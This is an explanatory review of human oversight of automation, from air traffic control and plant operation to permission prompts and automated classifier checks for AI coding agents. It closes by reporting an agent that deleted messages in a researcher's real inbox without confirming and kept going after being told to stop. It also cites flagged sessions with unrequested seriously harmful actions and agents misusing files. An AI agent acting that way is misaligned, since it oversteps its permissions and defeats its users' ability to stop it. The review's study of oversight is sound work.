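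In the dissertation *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), poor detection was also associated with high trust in air traffic control but low trust in the automation. The first association makes sense because pilots who trust a controller have less reason to question an instruction. The second is harder to explain, since pilots who distrust the automation should, if anything, check it more. Perhaps they used it less and so knew less about what it would normally do.

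The results show that an approval is weak evidence that the operator has understood and checked the action. They don't show that management by exception would have worked better. A pilot who misses a conflict when the system requires approval could easily miss it when the system acts without approval.

### Intervening too early or too late

Under management by exception, the operator has to decide when to step in but doesn't have to review every action. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed giving air traffic controllers this role. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong.

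Dekker and Woods studied what this would require of controllers. They gathered four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot around a radar picture of the future airspace and gave them a problem to solve together. In the scenario, one aircraft had lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after starting to climb. Its path crossed a stream of rush-hour traffic, and nobody knew whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

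The group considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but that would have caused a scramble and might have spaced them further apart than necessary. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have overwhelmed the controllers with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic, and one controller thought that could make the situation worse. A general warning wouldn't have helped much, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers left the problem to the approaching pilots, whose collision-avoidance displays might give them a better view of the situation.

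Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many aircraft on weak evidence. A controller who waits will know more, but may have to give detailed orders to a few aircraft while the situation is getting worse.

Dekker and Woods argue that training and experience can't remove this dilemma. If a controller intervenes early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. If a controller intervenes late and two aircraft come close, controllers may start intervening earlier, until a run of uneventful cases makes them wait longer again.

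The study was small and exploratory and used a static radar picture, so it can't show how often controllers would intervene too late in practice. But the participants had no strict time limit and still couldn't agree on a plan, which suggests that time pressure wasn't the only difficulty.

An alarm that signals when the controller should step in doesn't solve the problem, because the designer has to choose a threshold, which may also be too early or too late. The alarm may also measure the wrong thing. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what is normal or expected, from an exception, where whoever is handling the situation isn't coping or soon won't be. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but the controller needs to intervene only if their pilots aren't dealing with it. A distance-based alarm can detect the converging paths but not whether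 the pilots have a plan.

They suggest that automation should instead continuously show how much difficulty it is having, so that the operator can look into the cause before the automation reaches its limit. Olson describes an incident that shows why this could help. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at high altitude near San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew couldn't easily see this. When they disconnected the autopilot, they were surprised by how much force they needed. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before the crew regained control.

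The operator also has to know what to stop and how to stop it. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode for abandoning the landing. The automation trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down to continue the approach. They didn't realise the automation was counteracting their inputs, and the design at that time didn't let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

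Operators in other industries have also hesitated because they didn't understand what the automation was doing. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there couldn't tell how a manual correction would interact with the corrections the system was already making, so they often did nothing while the problem grew.

### Comparing the arrangements directly

Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, used an unmanned-aircraft simulator to compare management by consent with management by exception among pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background. The researchers found no significant difference in performance, workload or situation awareness between the two arrangements or among the three groups.

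Averages over a whole mission could hide a difference in cases where the automation proposes something wrong or the operator fails to respond. But the result gives designers a reason not to assume that asking for consent will make operators more aware of what is happening.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) included an arrangement in which the operator took the initiative. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in one of four ways: doing everything by hand, choosing among actions the automation proposed, delegating any of several tasks to the automation, or supervising a fully automatic plant.

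More automation generally improved performance while the plant ran normally, but reduced awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. Participants who could delegate tasks did better in normal operation than those who chose among proposals, but they were no more aware of the plant's condition and no better at handling faults. Participants who chose among proposals handled faults about as well as those working by hand.

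Delegation provided the efficiency of automation but not the awareness of manual work, though the researchers had hoped for both. An operator who has delegated a task no longer needs to follow it closely, even if the operator chose to delegate it. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 psychology students, found no difference between delegating tasks and choosing among proposals.

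### Who should move a task between operator and computer

An operator who has to ask for help may be too busy to notice that they need it. The computer could instead monitor the operator and take over part of the work when their performance drops. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) compared these options in two experiments for NASA.

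In the first experiment, 17 students had to keep the water level in two simulated reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit. They also had to click a bar whenever it turned red and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The computer could take over the gauges but not the other tasks.

Each student tried several arrangements. In one, the student decided when to hand over the gauges and when to take them back. In the others, the computer took the gauges when performance slipped, and either the student or the computer decided when the student would get them back. A tone and a change in the display signaled each transfer the computer made.

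The table gives averages for each monitoring period. The figures for the computer combine two rules for detecting a slip, one based on the reservoirs alone and one based on all three tasks.

| Who moved the gauges | Screen updates with gauges automated | Gauge events caught | Accidental key presses per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, both ways | 19 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Computer took them, student took them back | 53 | 93% | 6.1 |
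| Computer, both ways | 30 | 87% | 9.4 |

An accidental key press is a student's attempt to reset a gauge while the computer was in charge of it. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in a different mode. Students made these errors most often, relative to the time the gauges were automated, when the computer transferred control of the gauges in both directions. They made very few when they controlled the transfers themselves.

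Students who controlled the transfers kept the gauges for themselves most of the time, but the scoring encouraged this by giving them points for resetting a gauge and none when the computer did it. They averaged 1,714 points, compared with 1,367 in the lowest-scoring computer-controlled condition. When Montgomery added estimated points for the computer's resets, the scores were almost equal, at 1,872 and 1,869. None of the arrangements made a detectable difference to how well students controlled the reservoirs, their main task.

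The second experiment, with 18 other students, added a compromise. The computer signalled when the student should hand over the gauges or take them back, but the student had to press the key. If the student ignored the signal while the reason for it remained, the mode label changed colour in steps from white to red.

With this arrangement, students had the gauges automated for 39 updates, more than the 20 when they requested automation without signals but fewer than the 63 when the computer took over the gauges without asking. They caught 90% of gauge events, compared with 86% without signals and 95% when the computer took over.

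They also made no more mode errors than when the computer took the gauges and they took them back. Montgomery suggests that pressing the key helped students keep track of who was in charge. This is plausible, but the second experiment didn't include the arrangement in which the computer both took the gauges and gave them back, so the claim rests on comparing different students in two slightly different experiments.

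Montgomery also tested how quickly the computer should react. One rule triggered a transfer as soon as performance crossed a threshold, while the other did so only after performance had kept declining for two screen updates. With the slower rule, students had the gauges automated for 45 updates instead of 57, and the share of gauge events they caught fell only from 93.1% to 91.5%. Some of the slips that triggered the faster rule were apparently brief lapses that students could correct themselves. Waiting would be harder to justify in a task where two updates could decide the outcome.

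### When asking is worth the cost

Asking for consent takes up the operator's time in every case, but it prevents harm only when the action is unwanted and the operator refuses it. A simple rule compares the two. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wanted, *C* the loss from an unwanted action, *a* the chance that the operator approves an unwanted action, and *q* the cost of asking. The automation should ask when

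(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *C* > *q*.

If the automation acts without asking for consent, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it asks, the operator lets through a share *a* of the unwanted actions, so the expected loss from those actions falls to (1 − *p*) × *a* × *C*, but asking adds a loss of its own. The left side of the rule is the loss that asking prevents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 97% of actions are wanted, an unwanted action does 100 units of harm, and asking does one unit. If the operator approves 20% of unwanted actions, asking prevents an average of 2.4 units of harm (0.03 × 0.8 × 100), more than it causes. If the operator approves 86% of them, it prevents only 0.42 units, less than it causes. Asking does more harm than it prevents once the operator approves more than two-thirds of unwanted actions, which could happen if frequent requests make approval routine.

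When asking for consent isn't worthwhile, the designer has options besides letting the aid act without asking. The designer could make the request clearer, so that the operator catches more unwanted actions, or make the action easier to undo, which reduces the loss from a mistake. If the loss is large, it may be better to leave the action to the operator or require an independent check.

The rule also assumes that the operator can't stop an action once the automation has decided on it. Suppose the automation announces each action and allows time for a veto, and the operator stops half of the unwanted ones. The expected loss is then 1.5 units, compared with 1.6 units for asking the operator who approves only 20% of unwanted actions, including the loss from asking. The veto is better here only if watching for unwanted actions adds less than 0.1 units of loss. The case for consent therefore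 depends on how many more errors operators catch when they have to approve each action.

The rule ignores wanted actions that the operator wrongly refuses. If the operator refuses 5% of them and each refusal loses 50 units, asking adds an average loss of about 2.4 units (0.97 × 0.05 × 50). That would cancel out the benefit in the example, even before counting the burden of asking. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, points out that operators may distrust and reject a system's advice because its reasoning differs from their own, and sees this as one reason for the limited acceptance of automation in air traffic control.

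A more general account had appeared in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, argued that software should compare the expected value of acting with that of not acting, given how likely the user is to want the action. Acting is better above a certain probability, which depends on the consequences of both kinds of mistake. If *B* is the loss from failing to perform a wanted action, that probability is

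*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If an unwanted action causes a loss of 100 units and failing to take a wanted action causes a loss of 50, the software should act only if the user is more than 67% likely to want it to. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Horvitz applied this approach in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want a calendar entry. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or prepared an entry without asking. The user could also start LookOut by clicking an icon.

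LookOut limited the damage from a wrong guess by leaving the calendar entry open for the user to edit before saving, and by showing a whole week when it couldn't identify the day. It could therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than if it had sent out invitations itself. An aid that closes a valve or changes an aircraft's course may have no similarly harmless first step.

### Choosing the moment to ask

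A request for consent also interrupts whatever the operator is doing. For example, the automation in a plant may request permission to close a valve while the operator is dealing with another fault. McFarlane (1998), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, identified four ways to coordinate an interruption.

| Method | When the operator has to deal with the request | Likely drawback |
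|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once, whatever else is happening | It disrupts the other task |
| Negotiated | When the operator chooses, after a signal that a request is waiting | The operator may put it off too long |
| Mediated | When a go-between, such as another program, judges the moment suitable | The go-between may misjudge the moment |
| Scheduled | At fixed times, such as every ten minutes | An urgent request may have to wait |

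In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human–Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (2002) compared the four methods in an experiment with 36 people who worked on several computer tasks at once. The results supported his main hypothesis but gave only mixed support to the more detailed ones. He concluded that designers face trade-offs among the methods. He also noted that people can cope well with several activities at once if the system gives them suitable control over the interruptions.

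How long a request can wait depends on what happens if nobody answers it. If the valve can safely stay open for an hour, the operator can finish with the other fault first. If it has to close within two minutes, a request held for a convenient moment could expire before the operator sees it. The automation may then need to send the request immediately, or it could close the valve unless the operator objects.

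If the user didn't answer LookOut's question, the program treated the silence as a refusal and withdrew the question. How long it waited depended on how likely the user was to want help, and it waited longer if it detected the user saying something like "hmm". Treating silence as a refusal is a sensible default for an assistant that offers calendar help unprompted, since a user who ignores the offer has to make at most a few extra clicks.

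A computer can also look for a good moment to interrupt. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* describes a system that did this, and people returned to their main task significantly faster after the interruptions it timed. But that doesn't mean they dealt with the interruptions well, since an operator can also return quickly by approving requests without reading them.

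## What repetition does to alerts and approval requests

A doctor prescribes a drug, and the hospital's software warns that it may interact with another drug the patient takes. The doctor has seen this warning dozens of times without any consequence and dismisses it within a second. The doctor may have recognised the combination and known it was safe for this patient, or may no longer take in what the warnings say.

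The second possibility is habituation, in which people respond less to a message as it repeats, usually without consequence. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, habituation doesn't depend on false alarms. People can stop noticing even a warning that is always true if nothing ever follows from it.

Ignoring a message can also be a reasoned decision. Suppose the software gives 1,000 warnings and 50 of them call for a different prescription. At ten seconds each, a doctor spends almost three hours reading them, or 200 seconds for every warning that matters. That time is well spent if the 50 warnings prevent poisonings, but probably not if they prevent mild headaches. A doctor who stops reading warnings about headaches has made a sensible choice, though switching most of them off would be better.

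### Why a high override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of alerts that people dismiss. Two doctors can have the same override rate but catch different numbers of important warnings. For example, both might override 955 of the same 1,000 warnings, 50 of which matter. One reads them all and acts on 45 of the 50 that matter. The other reads none and stops at 45 at random, which catches only two or three important ones.

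Telling these doctors apart requires knowing which warnings mattered and what each doctor did with them. Experts can judge afterwards whether each override was appropriate, or an experimenter can plant a message that everyone should act on.

People may respond less to repeated warnings because of habituation or learning. After 50 warnings about harmless drug combinations, a doctor has good reason to expect the next combination to be harmless too. Changing the warnings is a better way to distinguish habituation from learning than measuring the decline. If doctors hear that the warnings now cover only dangerous combinations, those who had decided not to read them should start reading them again, while habituated doctors may keep clicking past them.

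Designers can also make a warning harder to ignore. A passive alert appears on the screen without stopping the work, an interruptive alert requires a click before the doctor can continue, and a blocking alert prevents the order from going through. Stronger alerts make doctors less likely to overlook important warnings, but they also make unimportant ones more burdensome. Interruptive alerts add to the clicking that wears down doctors' attention. A blocking alert can delay a drug that the patient urgently needs if the software wrongly blocks the order.

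### Permission prompts for AI agents

Approval requests raise the same problem, because an operator who has approved 50 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it. This now happens often to people who supervise AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using other software. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent systems on the market ask for approval while they work. A single instruction to reorganise part of a program can lead to dozens of these prompts.

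Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without reviewing each command. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only three commands in 100 were unwanted, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

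Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are willing to refuse when they disagree. However, there is far more to disagree with in a plan than in a command to list the files in a folder, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. They could therefore read plans and commands equally carefully and still reject many more plans.

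Some users stop the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Turning off a prompt takes a deliberate decision, so these users haven't necessarily become habituated. But the effect on safety is similar, because nobody reviews a dangerous command before it runs.

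### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also reported an experiment that gives better evidence than an approval rate because it used a planted command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The company then compared the testers with auto mode, in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky.

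The automated check blocked the command in 937 cases (89%), while 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also counted the cases in which only the tester or only the check caught the command. The remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
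| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, requiring approval from both the automated check and the human tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who met it after answering 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Habituation would produce this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start. Testers could also have learned from the earlier prompts that the agent was harmless, although that would be a poor reason to approve a plainly dangerous command.

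Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened to a test environment that wasn't theirs.

The artificial setting makes the result hard to apply to ordinary work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they had no code or data of their own to lose. The company also used the result to justify making its own product the default. The exact percentages may not carry over, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that moderate errors in either wouldn't change the conclusion for this kind of command.

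Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that an AI model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in general.

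The testers' results concern the review people actually give to a long series of prompts, so they don't show that a careful reviewer is worse than the automated check. Anthropic itself says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. But by the rule for when to ask, asking a reviewer who approves 86% of unwanted actions can easily do more harm than good.

### Which prompts people read

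Developers' own accounts suggest that they limit how much attention they give permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

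Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated area where it could do little damage. These are reasonable ways to save effort, and they would produce a high approval rate even without habituation.

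33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely at them. The cause could be habituation or growing confidence in an agent that had behaved well, and users may not know which applies to them. The true share may be higher, since people don't readily admit to being careless.

Saving close review for risky requests works only if operators can spot those requests at a glance. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Most (64%) often did so for at least one type. Even for reading passwords and other sensitive files, the type with the lowest share, 21% often did so, compared with 36% for using the internet or outside services.

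Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote weren't reliably more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Reviewing the code can miss a harmful action, because the damage may never appear in the finished code. For example, an agent can copy a password to a public website and then write a good program.

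Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and grow more careless. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it suggests that warning developers about incidents won't by itself make them read prompts.

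### Fewer prompts and rules written in advance

If too many prompts wear people out, showing fewer should help. For example, an AI model can approve routine actions, or users can write rules in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended towards either frequent prompts or automated review that users could neither inspect nor control.

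Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying travel insurance for $12, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

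One group had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, an AI model had already approved eight of the necessary actions, so participants saw only ten prompts, including all seven for actions beyond the task. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

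| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for such actions that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Automated review removed eight easy prompts out of 18, so the share that deserved a refusal rose from 39% to 70%. Participants still didn't refuse more of the actions that went beyond the task. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, up from 8, but that may only be because the remaining decisions were harder. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much habituation, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit for someone who faces hundreds of prompts a week.

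The group with user-written rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. After adjustment for the order and type of action, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group asked to approve each action. It was 14.5 points below the rate with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves later in the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

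A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule. Before the simulated day began, participants had said whether they would allow certain actions. But in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for an action the participant had answered "never" to, the participant approved it.

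It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more. Part of the difference comes from which prompts they saw, because anyone firmly opposed to an action could have blocked it with a "never" rule and would not have been prompted. That can't explain all of it, because even if participants would have refused every unwanted action they weren't prompted about, they would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), more than in either of the other groups. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but this is a guess, since Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

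Random assignment covered only part of the sample, because Yan later recruited more people for the group with user-written rules alone, which was smaller than the others. In the original sample of 94, that group had only 16 members, but its rate of blocking unwanted actions was still 25.0 points lower than that of the group that approved everything, so the later recruits didn't create the result.

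Yan was also the study's only author, and some of the labels are open to dispute. A call to the airport to confirm the flight counted as unwanted, although nearly everyone approved it. Without that action, approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before. A larger limitation is that the simulation lasted only minutes and put nobody's money or privacy at risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so satisfaction with a permission system is a poor guide to how well it protects people.

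### Raw commands and their consequences

People have little reason to read a prompt they can't understand. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents misused files or had a flaw that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both. People publish complaints mainly when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't show how often approval fails.

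In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The commands changed "hello" to "replaced" in one file, but the user had to work that out from the code. The prompt also included an option to skip future approval requests for the editing command, which can change many other files.

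Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, and the script can contain any instructions. Reading every word of the prompt tells the user almost nothing about the risk. Closer attention therefore wouldn't have helped a user who approved the request without reading it, though the approval may look like habituation. The user would have to open the script, which takes much longer than reading the prompt.

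Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. The computer would hold back the agent's changes to files until the end, then let the user review them together in a list of what the agent had added, altered or deleted. The user would make one decision about what the commands did instead of repeatedly guessing what a command will do. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so the system would still have to ask before taking them.

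Clear wording isn't enough either. All the prompts in Yan's experiment described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and people still approved at least 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They presumably understood what "Read your private messages" meant, but the prompts didn't tell them that nobody had asked the assistant to do it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. A prompt could do this by stating which part of the user's request the action serves, or that it serves none. However, an agent that has misunderstood the request may give a convincing but wrong answer.

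### Approving a whole plan

Reviewing a plan gives the user one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones. It also addresses the most common reasons developers intervene. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can spot a wrong direction in a plan before the agent has done any work, but they may not be able to spot it from a prompt to approve a single command.

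Approving a plan doesn't mean approving every action it leads to. "Clean up the project folder" may be a reasonable step, but the agent may carry it out by deleting files the user needs. Airline pilots had similar trouble with automation that followed a correct instruction in an unexpected way. A user who has approved the plan may be even less inclined to question the delete command, since it appears to follow from something they already accepted.

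A designer could therefore combine approval of the plan with a few later requests at points where a mistake would be serious. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. Both results measure preferences, and people who want such requests may still approve them without much thought.

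The system could also learn from earlier answers. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule that allows messages to that person while still requiring approval for messages to anyone else. But the user may be approving out of fatigue, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because that would turn careless clicks into permanent permission. Asking the user to confirm the rule reduces this risk only if the user reads the question.

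### Automatic approval with more interruptions

Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

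These users have in effect moved from management by consent to management by exception. Once they approve actions automatically, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a prompt and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise without any improvement in supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes the pattern as a sign that people develop a better sense of when to step in as their trust grows, which may be true of some users.

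The change in approvals is ambiguous too. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so part of the shift may come from people who always wanted to give the agent more independence and eventually found the setting for it. People who use Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

The survey of 203 developers found little sign that people make up for automatic approval by supervising more closely elsewhere. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when a prompt did appear, and they used no more safeguards than others. The study of Claude Code counted interruptions but did not measure whether they came in time to prevent harm, which matters most when nobody approves actions beforehand.

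Approval requests and stop commands also have to work. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it continued after she told it to stop.
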